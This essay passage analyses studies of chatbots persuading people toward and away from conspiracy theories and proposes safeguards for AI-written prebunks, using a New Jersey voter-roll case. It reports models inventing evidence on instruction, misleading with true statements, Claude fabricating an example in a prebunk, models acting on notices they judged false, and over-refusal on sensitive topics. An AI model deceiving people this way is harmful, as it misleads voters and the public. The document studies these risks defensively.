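Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point in favour of the truth to 4 points in favour of the conspiracy theory.

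Study 2 repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o and found similar results. Confidence in the theory rose 11.9 points when the model argued for it and fell 12.9 points when the model argued against it. Despite its ordinary safeguards, GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

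Very large changes were more common toward the truth. In Study 1, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far. Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, whereas debunking led a smaller number to give it up. Part of the difference may be due to where participants started. Their average was 55, which left more room to fall than to rise, and someone who started at 65 could not have risen by 40 points.

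Participants did not seem to hold the deception against the chatbot. In Study 1, they rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more when the chatbot had promoted a theory than when it had debunked one. A later analysis in the same paper pools all four studies and reports better ratings for the debunking chatbot. The paper does not explain the conflict. In the pooled analysis, the gap in ratings did not depend on how many of the chatbot's claims were false.

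### Instructing the model to be truthful

In Study 3, standard GPT-4o had to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while trying to persuade. This is a truth constraint, an instruction or trained disposition that limits a model to accurate claims. The table compares the three studies. Its figures for false claims cover checkable statements that supported the model's assigned side. Another model rated the accuracy of these statements using web search.

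| | Study 1: no safeguards | Study 2: standard model | Study 3: truth constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief, arguing for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 | +4.55 |
| Change in belief, arguing against it | −12.1 | −12.9 | −10.98 |
| False claims, arguing for the theory | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims, arguing against it | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Conversations in which the model promoted the theory as instructed | 97% | 97% | 85% |

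The constraint removed more than 60% of the model's power to promote conspiracy theories and did not significantly weaken debunking. It worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not follow its instructions to argue for the theory. Often it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations the model did argue for the theory, but its honest arguments had 64% of the effect of the standard model's arguments in Study 2.

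Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations in which the model failed to follow its instructions. Their own figures suggest a more even split. If belief rose by 4.55 points overall and fell by 14.4 points in 14.8% of conversations, then in the other 85.2% it must have risen by about

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) ÷ 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points.

Weaker arguments account for the drop from 11.9 to 7.8, and the conversations that turned into debunking account for the further drop to 4.55. By this rough calculation, weaker arguments explain slightly more than half of the total reduction.

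The researchers did not randomly assign participants to the different studies. They recruited the Study 3 sample separately, and its average age was 48, compared with 59 in Study 2. They also did not preregister Study 3. But debunking worked about equally well in all three samples, and age did not predict how easily the chatbots persuaded people, so differences between the participants probably don't explain so large a drop. A bigger limitation is that anyone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would leave the instruction out, so it can only be a safeguard if somebody else imposes it.

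### Misleading people with true statements

Even with the constraint, belief in the theories rose. In all three studies, most of what the model said in favour of the theories was accurate. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, both close to the study's average, and by 5.1 in Study 3. These figures show that a model can raise belief in a conspiracy theory without making many false claims. They do not rule out that accuracy makes a model less persuasive, because the model may have found accurate material more easily for the more plausible theories.

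Paltering is misleading people with statements that are each true. A model arguing that governments drug the population from the air could mention that aircraft seed clouds with silver iodide, and that the US Army released a chemical powder over American cities in the 1950s. It would leave out that cloud seeding is meant to produce rain, that the Army was studying how particles spread, and that the white trails behind airliners are ice. War on Fakes used the same method when it pointed out that a body in Bucha had changed position. A fact-checker who checked each claim in such an argument would find none that were false.

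Language models readily slant true information, even when nobody tells them to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations three facts in favour of a decision, such as buying a financial product, and three against it. Each configuration wrote a neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more people to invest.

The models hardly ever dropped an unfavourable fact, but they tended to put the favourable ones earlier and to describe all of them in more favourable language. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". On a scale from −1 to 1, the wording shifted towards the institution's goal by between 0.15 and 0.30, depending on the model. Giannouris and colleagues did not test how this affected readers. Their task also left little room for selection, since a summary of six facts can easily include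 them all, whereas a model defending a theory about the Kennedy assassination can choose from thousands of documents.

Training may make paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. After this training, a shopping assistant's paltering harmed users' decisions nearly twice as much as before, and more than any other misleading technique in the study.

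Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is less necessary when models are free to lie. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), models and people argued for right and wrong answers to science questions and were allowed to say false things. Only 1.4% of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. The true share is uncertain because human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Their disagreement also suggests that paltering would be hard to police.

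### Differences between four newer models

Study 4 replaced GPT-4o with four of the most capable models at the time. They had their default safeguards and were again allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief, arguing for the theory | Change in belief, arguing against it | Promoted the theory as instructed | False claims when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
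| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | fell | 21% | 3.6% |

Claude, Grok and Gemini followed the prompt and shifted people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was told to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. Belief therefore fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. GPT-5.2 behaved as if it were under a strict truth constraint, although the prompt contained none.

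Claude made false claims at about half the rate of Grok and Gemini, yet its estimated effect in favour of the theories was the largest of the three. This is a further sign that persuasion does not depend on how much a model makes up, though with only three models, other differences between them could explain the result.

All four developers have since released newer models, so the figures apply only to the versions tested. A model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories may also still promote other falsehoods. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series as GPT-5.2, and in 702 conversations it never conceded that its assigned answer was wrong. Their prompt explained that participants had agreed to temporary deception and would learn the truth afterwards, and the questions were harmless. Someone who wants a prebunk against an accurate report could invent a similar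 justification, and the report might not resemble a well-known conspiracy theory.

### Corrections and public posts

After rating their theory a second time, everyone who had heard arguments for it read that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim in it. Afterward, they rated the theory a third time. In Study 1, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. In Study 2, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. The participant who had become 99% confident about the chemical spraying ended at 10%.

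The conditions for correction were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, the researchers admitted the deception, and the correcting model had access to exactly what the first one had written. People misled by a chatbot at home would rarely have any of these advantages. Costello and colleagues also did not test whether the corrected beliefs lasted.

Study 4 also measured what people would say in public. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2.

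Promotion had much less effect. The share willing to publish a post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, the share fell by 20.8 points. The paper reports a 28 to 1 advantage for debunking in the full sample, but that ratio is largely due to GPT-5.2, which mostly debunked in both groups. Among conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the ratio was about 3 to 1.

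Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Debunking reduced willingness to share even among people whose belief had not fallen. If real posts follow the same pattern, a false claim that a chatbot persuades people to believe may spread less from person to person than the average change in belief suggests.

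### Why factual-looking content persuades

Participants cannot easily check a date, document or statistic during a conversation, so an invented one can be as persuasive as a real one. Several experiments suggest that chatbots are persuasive because they supply such details.

In the *Just the Facts* experiments, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of a debunking conversation at a time. Removing facts and reasoning cut the effect by about two thirds. Those conversations contained an average of 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and the model used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead. Because these conversations lacked both facts and logical argument, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Other changes made no detectable difference, though the experiment could reliably detect only large ones. Belief fell by 11.6 points when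 the model was instructed to inform people rather than persuade them, and by 13.8 points when its answers were half as long.

In all of those conversations, the models argued against conspiracy theories. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered both sides of 707 British political issues, with 76,977 participants and 19 models. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

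When instructed to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the errors were a by-product of making so many claims and did not themselves persuade people. Llama 3.1 became no more persuasive when they instructed it to fabricate information, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

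The truth constraint greatly weakened the case for conspiracy theories, which is odd if falsehoods add nothing to persuasion. The number of checkable claims per conversation was similar in Study 2 (12.6) and Study 3 (12.0), so the constraint did not work by making the model say less. The difference in topics is the probable explanation. Real facts support either side of a disputed policy, such as a tax or a building programme, so a model gains little by inventing more. Few real facts directly support a false conspiracy theory. Without the constraint, a model can invent a memo as proof of the plot, but with it, the model can only hint at the plot through true statements, such as facts about cloud seeding.

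Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people on immigration and the minimum wage. In the first, the information prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues did not increase persuasion overall. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect on support from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and made little difference to the other three models. Facts may still matter, because a model told only to persuade may already rely on them.

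### When the truth has an advantage

Costello and colleagues deliberately recruited undecided people. Jones and colleagues found an advantage for the truth only among people who were already confident, which suggests that this choice of participants matters.

Jones and colleagues asked participants 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if the two were the same size. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, and then a model or another person argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and the model's record of accuracy could not bias the comparison. The models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one.

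| Participant's initial answer | Persuaded, if 50% confident | Persuaded, if 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right, so the model argued for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong, so the model argued for the truth | 83% | 77% |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model. Truth had an advantage of about 1 point among people who were 50% confident, consistent with the nearly equal effects in Studies 1 and 2. The advantage was about 17 points among people who were 90% confident, nearly all of it because those who were confidently right kept their view. The analysis was exploratory, and truth may have a larger advantage on science questions with a provable answer than on historical or political ones.

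In the one experiment that included human persuaders, they succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap was wider for people, but not significantly so. The pattern is still relevant to the argument that prebunks against true claims should be harder to write. People may struggle to invent a convincing case for something false, and a language model could do much of that work for them.

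### From persuasion to prebunking

The models in Jones and colleagues' experiments sometimes argued against correct answers to science questions. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had an AI system dispute accurate news headlines. Half of their 1,192 American participants rated true and false news headlines, and the other half rated true and false trivia statements. The system then labeled each statement true or false, and for some participants it added a short explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the labels were wrong.

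On a five-point scale, a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points compared with a right one, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the paper reports falls of 1.72 and 0.72. These look like interaction terms, which measure the difference between the effects on true and false headlines. If so, the actual falls were about 1.0 and 0.4 points. Either way, a false explanation made people doubt accurate news more than a false verdict alone did.

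One of the trivia items that Danry and colleagues print is mislabeled. It treats the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and the correct explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. The headline results do not depend on this item. More importantly for prebunking, participants saw each headline before the AI discredited it, so the explanations were false debunks, like most of the checks on War on Fakes.

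A prebunk against accurate information would in some ways have an easier task than the chatbots in Costello and colleagues' studies. The chatbots had to move people's beliefs about 12 points, while a prebunk succeeds if their beliefs don't change when the accurate report arrives. It also does not need a conversation. In *Just the Facts*, a single message written for the individual had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments a 200-word message had about two thirds.

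But persuading someone of a belief does not necessarily make them resistant to later attacks on it. McGuire found that giving people reasons in favour of a belief strengthened it more than anything else he tried, but did little to protect it. The belief that GPT-4o created in Studies 1 and 2 was similarly vulnerable, since a single correction eliminated it. Participants saw no attack on the belief before that correction, and nothing in the experiment was designed to prepare them for one. If the chatbot had warned them to expect a dishonest rebuttal, as in Begby's account of evidential preemption, it might have raised belief by less but made the increase harder to reverse.

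The audience would also differ, because people usually receive a prebunk to protect something they already believe, whereas these participants were unsure. People who were confidently wrong in Jones and colleagues' experiments still accepted the right answer 77% of the time, but nobody had warned them against it.

A small change to Study 2 would test this. The model would first warn half of the misled participants that a correction was coming and refute a weak version of it. Everyone would then have the same corrective conversation, followed by a debriefing. If belief in the false claim fell as far in the warned group as in the unwarned group, the prebunk would have failed to protect that belief.

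## Safeguards from choice of target to publication

A prebunk can discredit accurate information by mistake or on purpose. An election office mainly needs protection against its own errors, while a propagandist will skip any check he can. One prebunk from the August 2024 election experiment shows where safeguards could apply. Claude wrote it to counter the rumour that voter rolls contained many ineligible people whose votes may have counted, and Linegar and colleagues gave it to voters without human review.

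### Choosing the target

The attack article for this rumour, from Breitbart, reported that New Jersey's voter rolls listed nearly 2,400 people aged 105 or older. The figure came from *New Jersey* (2022), a report by the Public Interest Legal Foundation, a conservative group that sues states for access to voter records.

The foundation had counted 2,398 entries with birth dates in 1917 or earlier. It did not claim that anybody had voted under these names, and it suggested wrong birth dates and poorly maintained rolls as possible causes. One entry belonged to Patrick DePaola, a printer for the *New York Times* who registered in 1927 and died in 2010, aged 105. In 2022 the rolls still showed him as an active voter.

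Checking the article against this report separates its data from the inference of fraud.

| Claim | What the foundation's report supports |
|---|---|
| The rolls listed 2,398 people aged 105 or older | A direct count of entries, though not of living people |
| The rolls held 8,239 duplicate registrations | Also a count, with clerical errors as the most common kind |
| Most of some 33,500 records with placeholder birth dates came from two strongly Democratic counties | The two counties appear to account for about 41% |
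| Ineligible people's votes may have counted | No evidence for the very old entries; possible double votes among the duplicates, from which the foundation drew no conclusion |

A fair prebunk would accept the first two claims and explain that a name on the voter roll doesn't mean someone voted. Claude instead invented a report that a "Midwest State" had over 10,000 registered voters aged 150 or older and that officials were hiding massive fraud. It called these claims "entirely false and misleading". Its first explanation was that many registration systems use a placeholder, such as 1 January 1900, when a voter's birth date is missing.

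That explanation probably doesn't fit the 2,398 entries. The foundation separately reported 33,572 records with placeholder or fictitious birth dates, most commonly 1 January 1800. If it had counted those records among people born before 1918, the total would almost certainly have been far higher. A reader who had learned Claude's explanation would have dismissed an accurate number for the wrong reason.

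Claude's absurd example may have been literally true of New Jersey. Anyone with a birth date of 1 January 1800 is more than 200 years old in the records, and a third of the placeholder records would be enough to produce 10,000 such people. The accusation of fraud was false, but the prebunk did not separate it from the claim about recorded ages.

Claude's point about scale was sound. Its example was 2,000 voters with odd birth dates out of 5 million, or 0.04%, and New Jersey's 2,398 entries are about the same share of its rolls.

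A written rule could prevent this kind of mistake. It would require someone to list each factual claim in the target before drafting a prebunk, trace it to the original record, and mark the claims that the record contradicts. The prebunk could then refute only those claims and any conclusions that don't follow from the remaining ones. No experiment appears to have tested such a rule, but the record needed in this case was a short public document.

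A dishonest publisher can follow the rule and still mislead readers. He could correctly refute the article's mistake about the two counties, then present the refutation as proof that the whole article is false. War on Fakes did much the same with Bucha.

### When the official source is wrong

Claude's source of verified facts was CISA's *Election Security Rumor vs. Reality*, the US government page that the election studies relied on. CISA warned that the page was not meant for claims about particular jurisdictions, so it could not be used to verify claims about New Jersey. CISA also wrote that officials use placeholder birth dates "in rare instances". Claude's phrase "many voter registration systems" does not strictly contradict this, but it makes the practice sound more common.

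Official information can also be wrong without anyone in the office knowing. In July 2026, New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, announced that a software error had put about 6,600 noncitizens on the voter rolls between June 2023 and June 2024 (Greene, 2026, *Thousands of Non-Citizens Registered to Vote in New Jersey*). They had been applying for driving licences or identity cards and had answered "no" on a keypad when asked if they were citizens, according to Wildstein (2026), in *New Jersey discloses 6,600 non-citizens were on New Jersey voter rolls*.

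By August the state had deleted about 5,100 of the registrations and blocked roughly 1,450 more until county officials could review them. It estimated that about 340 of the registrants had voted, slightly fewer than it first thought, according to *Over 5K removed from NJ voter rolls after noncitizen registration, governor says* (Hayes, 2026). The 6,600 registrants were less than 0.1% of the state's registered voters, and Sherrill said there was no evidence that they had swayed an election.

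These people were already on the rolls when voters read Claude's prebunks in August 2024. If an election office had assured New Jersey residents that month that no noncitizens were registered, a fact-checker comparing the text with official sources would have found nothing wrong. The only protection is to choose wording that would remain true if cases came to light later, such as "officials have found very few cases" rather than "this does not happen". Claude's prebunk on voter rolls allowed for "occasional errors", so the later news did not refute it.

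Two authorities can also contradict each other. Five days before Sherrill's announcement, President Trump said that as many as 35,152 noncitizens were on New Jersey's voter rolls, a figure from the Department of Homeland Security. Greene writes that the department did not explain how it reached its numbers. The Daily Signal's *6,600 Noncitizens Added to NJ Voter Rolls, Sherrill Admits* disputes this, citing a letter in which the department said it had compared the rolls with federal immigration records and found 19,497 registrations that matched on name, birth date, address and Social Security number.

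That leaves 15,655 registrations. The Public Interest Legal Foundation's *New Report Finds Over 32,000 Questionable Voter Records in New Jersey*, a later review, counts the same number with placeholder or fictitious birth dates. The match suggests the department added those records to its total. If it did, more than two fifths of the supposed noncitizens are people whose birth date is missing, which is not evidence about their citizenship.

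An office that had prebunked Trump's claim that week would have been right to doubt the number. But if it had told people that no noncitizens were on the rolls, Governor Sherrill would have proved it wrong within days. When she announced the error, she also said that Trump had "zero credibility" on election integrity. Attacking the speaker like this encourages people to reject everything he says on the subject, including the part that has just turned out to be true.

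### When the authority changes

CISA's page is available only as an archived copy from January 2025. The agency has also withdrawn from much of its election work. Officials quoted in OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) say the agency eliminated the staff who dealt with election security and foreign influence. Votebeat (2026) reports that election officials who had come to trust the agency over several years no longer do.

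The federal government's message has changed too. The White House's *Election Integrity* page now tells Americans that they were "blatantly lied to" about the security of voting machines. The White House's *SETTING THE RECORD STRAIGHT* (2026) answers critics of the president's July speech in pairs headed "CLAIM" and "FACT", much as CISA had paired each rumour with a reality. Yet according to ABC News' *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026), the intelligence reports that the White House released with the speech described election systems that "would be difficult to manipulate". Greene adds that an Associated Press review of the reports found no support for claims of widespread fraud.

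A prebunk template does not protect against a change in the source of its facts. Linegar and colleagues' prompt includes a space for official facts, and the model treats any text put there as established. If someone replaced CISA's text with the White House's, the same prompt could produce a prebunk against accurate statements about how officials test voting machines. Nobody has published a test of this.

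To depend less on one authority, publishers can save a dated copy of each source and require a second source that the same officeholder does not control, such as a court ruling, an audit or the underlying data. When two authorities disagree and neither has published its evidence, publishers can explain the disagreement instead of writing a prebunk.

These precautions help an honest office whose usual source has become unreliable. They do little where one government controls the courts, the statistics and the press. In such a country, the government probably controls the office writing the prebunks too.

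### Drafting with a model that may object

Adding an instruction to make only true statements made GPT-4o much less persuasive in favour of conspiracy theories, but a model can follow that instruction and still mislead with true statements. It might not have improved the New Jersey prebunk, because what Claude wrote about placeholder dates was true in general but didn't explain the figure in question. A more useful instruction would tell the model to check the target claim before writing and to stop if the claim is accurate, though a propagandist would leave out both instructions.

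He cannot so easily remove a model's trained tendency to refuse or object. That tendency could protect accurate reports only if the model recognises them as accurate, but the best recent evidence is about whether chatbots recognise false ones.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six popular chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it. NPR counted an answer as a successful debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion.

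The chatbots succeeded about three quarters of the time. They also left false stories wholly unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. A search counted as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

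Some of the failures would be serious in a draft. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had circulated a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

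All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that disputed the premise of every question would have scored perfectly. The researchers did not ask why Russia had shelled the monastery, so the results don't show whether the chatbots also dispute true premises. Whether they do is more relevant to a prebunk against accurate information, because a prompt that asks for a refutation implies that the target is false. The chatbots were also answering questions, and might be less critical when asked to write a text.

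The language of the request also matters. When the researchers asked in English how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard describes a test in which DeepSeek, asked a similar question in Mandarin, relied on the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

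Refusing to answer is a cruder safeguard than objecting to a premise. Between August 2024 and September 2025, AI companies made their chatbots decline fewer questions and gave them web access. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), this made the chatbots more useful for some questions, but they repeated false claims twice as often.

However, more refusals would not necessarily protect the truth. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive. A model trained this way might refuse to defend an accurate report and still agree to attack it.

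### Models that are themselves misled

A model may act on information that it rates as doubtful. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices, such as fraudulent payment requests or incorrect schedule details, each paired with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. A model first rated how credible a notice was, from 1 to 7. It then received a user's request to act on the notice, along with simulated tools for doing so.

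Even when the models had rated a false notice at 3 or below, they carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Rating the notice first reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average.

Kanaan and colleagues also tried prebunking the models. In the main test, a short forewarning worked at least as well as longer prebunks with examples and refutations, but it made most of the models less willing to act on genuine notices too.

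| Model | Acted on false notices: no warning → warning | Acted on genuine notices: no warning → warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Discernment (d′), calculated from these actions, fell from about 1.8 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and from about 1.1 to 0.7 for Llama. The warning made both models more cautious but not more selective, although it improved their credibility ratings. The same pattern in people would be a response bias.

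The experiment tested tool use, not writing, and four of the five models were fairly small. Still, it suggests that asking a model whether a report is true before asking it to write a prebunk is worthwhile but not enough. The model might answer that the report looks accurate and then refute it as instructed. A person or a separate program should read the answer and stop the process if the report appears accurate.

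### Human review

Caltech describes the election template as a way to write prebunks for new rumours "without the need for further human review", and mentions no step in which anyone checks that the rumour is false. The team has released a public demonstration of the tool and hopes that election officials will use it. It is also developing chatbots that draw on the laws and procedures of a voter's own state, which would supply the local information that CISA's page lacks.

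The comparison behind the claim about human review measured persuasion, not accuracy, and there is good reason to expect models to make errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from four leading chatbots contained at least one factual error. Giving a model sources does not remove the problem. NPR describes research from Washington University in St. Louis which found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

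Reviewers missed the wrong percentage in the voter fraud prebunk, so review needs more structure than a read-through. A reviewer should see each factual statement beside the passage that supports it, redo every calculation, and read the target article in full. In the New Jersey case, a reviewer with the foundation's report at hand would have seen that placeholder dates had their own heading. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, also suggests asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again. He finds that this usually improves the answer. It takes almost no effort, but the second answer needs the same checks.

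This kind of review takes time, which an AI template is supposed to save. An office could keep a set of reviewed general explanations, for example of how counties remove dead people from the rolls, and check only the new claims when a rumour appears. These safeguards don't restrain someone who intends to mislead, because he can appoint reviewers who agree with him.

### Testing with true items

A prebunk can make people doubt true reports even if every sentence in it is accurate. The only way to find out whether it does is to ask people about some true reports. Kanaan and colleagues' pairs are a good example to follow, because each false notice is matched with a genuine one on the same subject and in the same style.

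For the New Jersey prebunk, one true item could be that a software error put about 6,600 noncitizens on the rolls, paired with the false claim that most of them later voted. Another could be the count of 2,398 very old entries, paired with the false claim that the state had confirmed votes in all of their names. Half of the participants would read the prebunk and half an unrelated text, and everyone would then judge all the items. The items should include the accurate information in the attack article, since the prebunk is most likely to discredit that information.

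Discernment should be the main measure, so the first condition for passing is a rise in d′, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. But d′ can rise while belief in true items falls, as long as belief in false ones falls enough. A second condition should therefore limit the loss of true belief. If p is the share of true items among the reports people actually see on the subject, the prebunk increases the number of correct judgements only when

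(1 − p) × fall in belief in false items > p × fall in belief in true items.

Suppose 80% of reports about voter rolls are true and the prebunk lowers acceptance of false ones by 12 percentage points. The prebunk then does more harm than good if it lowers acceptance of true ones by more than 3 points. The researchers would set such a limit before the trial, and the prebunk would pass only if the confidence interval ruled out a larger fall. Finding no significant fall would not be enough, because a small trial can easily miss one.

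Meeting this standard requires a large sample. If people normally accept 70% of true items and each participant judges one, a test would need about 3,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that a harmless prebunk keeps any fall in acceptance within a 3-point limit. Fewer people would be needed if each judged several true items. The August 2024 experiment had roughly 430 people in each group for any one rumour, so with one true item each it could have ruled out only falls of more than about 6 points.

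An office could not run such a trial for every rumour, but it could test the template on a range of subjects, repeat the test when it changes the model or the prompt, and run smaller checks on individual prebunks. It would also test wording meant to limit spillover, such as a reminder that alarming reports are sometimes true.

A propagandist could use the same trial to test several drafts and publish the one that most lowered belief in the true items.

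### Disclosure and corrections

Readers can judge a prebunk better if they know who published it, when, and on what evidence. Knowing only that AI wrote it seems to help less, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label reduced persuasion only when it also quoted the chatbot's instructions.

European law mostly concerns disclosure of AI use. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

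The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers more time to comply for systems already on the market, but did not propose delaying the rule on published text.

The exception gives publishers a reason to have someone review their prebunks, but the law does not define how thorough the review must be. Neither the rule nor the exception depends on whether the text is true, so an election office that checks every figure and a propaganda outlet whose editor approves every post could both publish without a label.

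Corrections matter because even a careful prebunk can become wrong. An office could date each prebunk, record where it appeared, and name someone to recheck it when new evidence emerges. After the New Jersey announcement, for example, the office would search its old material for statements about noncitizens and send any correction through the channels that carried the original. Corrections worked well in Costello and colleagues' experiments, though under much easier conditions.

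An uncorrected prebunk can also mislead AI systems. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and others also found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. A false fact-check could presumably make them worse, and a later model might use it as a source for the next prebunk.

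### Company rules and deliberate misuse

AI companies can act against people who ignore all of these precautions. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban political campaigning, lobbying, and foreign or domestic election interference. Anthropic's September 2025 policy bans political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters for a campaign, but otherwise allows political writing.

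Both sets of rules depend mainly on the user's purpose. A party that used ChatGPT to prebunk a report about its candidate would break OpenAI's ban on campaigning whether the report was true or false. A ministry that prebunked an accurate report about a hospital might not be campaigning, in which case OpenAI would have to show deception, and someone would have to know that the report was accurate.

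Enforcement depends on what a company can see. OpenAI has closed accounts linked to covert campaigns, but a single request for a prebunk looks much the same whether the claim it targets is true or false. A user can also split the work, asking one company's model for weak counterarguments and another's for rebuttals, so that no company sees the finished text.

Companies can also fix individual answers without fixing the underlying weakness. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Anyone repeating the test would therefore need new stories.

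Most of these safeguards do not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers may attach rules to the licence, but they cannot monitor prompts or close an account. Users can also retrain such a model to stop it refusing requests. Some Chinese police teams reportedly already run models on their own systems. Account bans may delay people who lack the skill or equipment to run a model themselves, but not a government.

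Open-weight models can also cause honest errors. Lin and Blachez note that businesses outside China are adopting Chinese models because they are cheaper. A small newsroom or local authority that did the same could develop blind spots on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

The remaining safeguard against a determined publisher is that outsiders can check the claim. Outsiders used satellite images to refute the false account of Bucha, and the foundation's figures are enough to show both Breitbart's mistake about the two counties and the weakness in Claude's explanation. Outsiders don't need the publisher's cooperation, but they usually check the claim after people have seen the prebunk, and they can do so only while the records are open. New Jersey refused to give the foundation the state's manuals for maintaining the voter rolls, citing the risk of hacking, and the foundation sued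 to get them.
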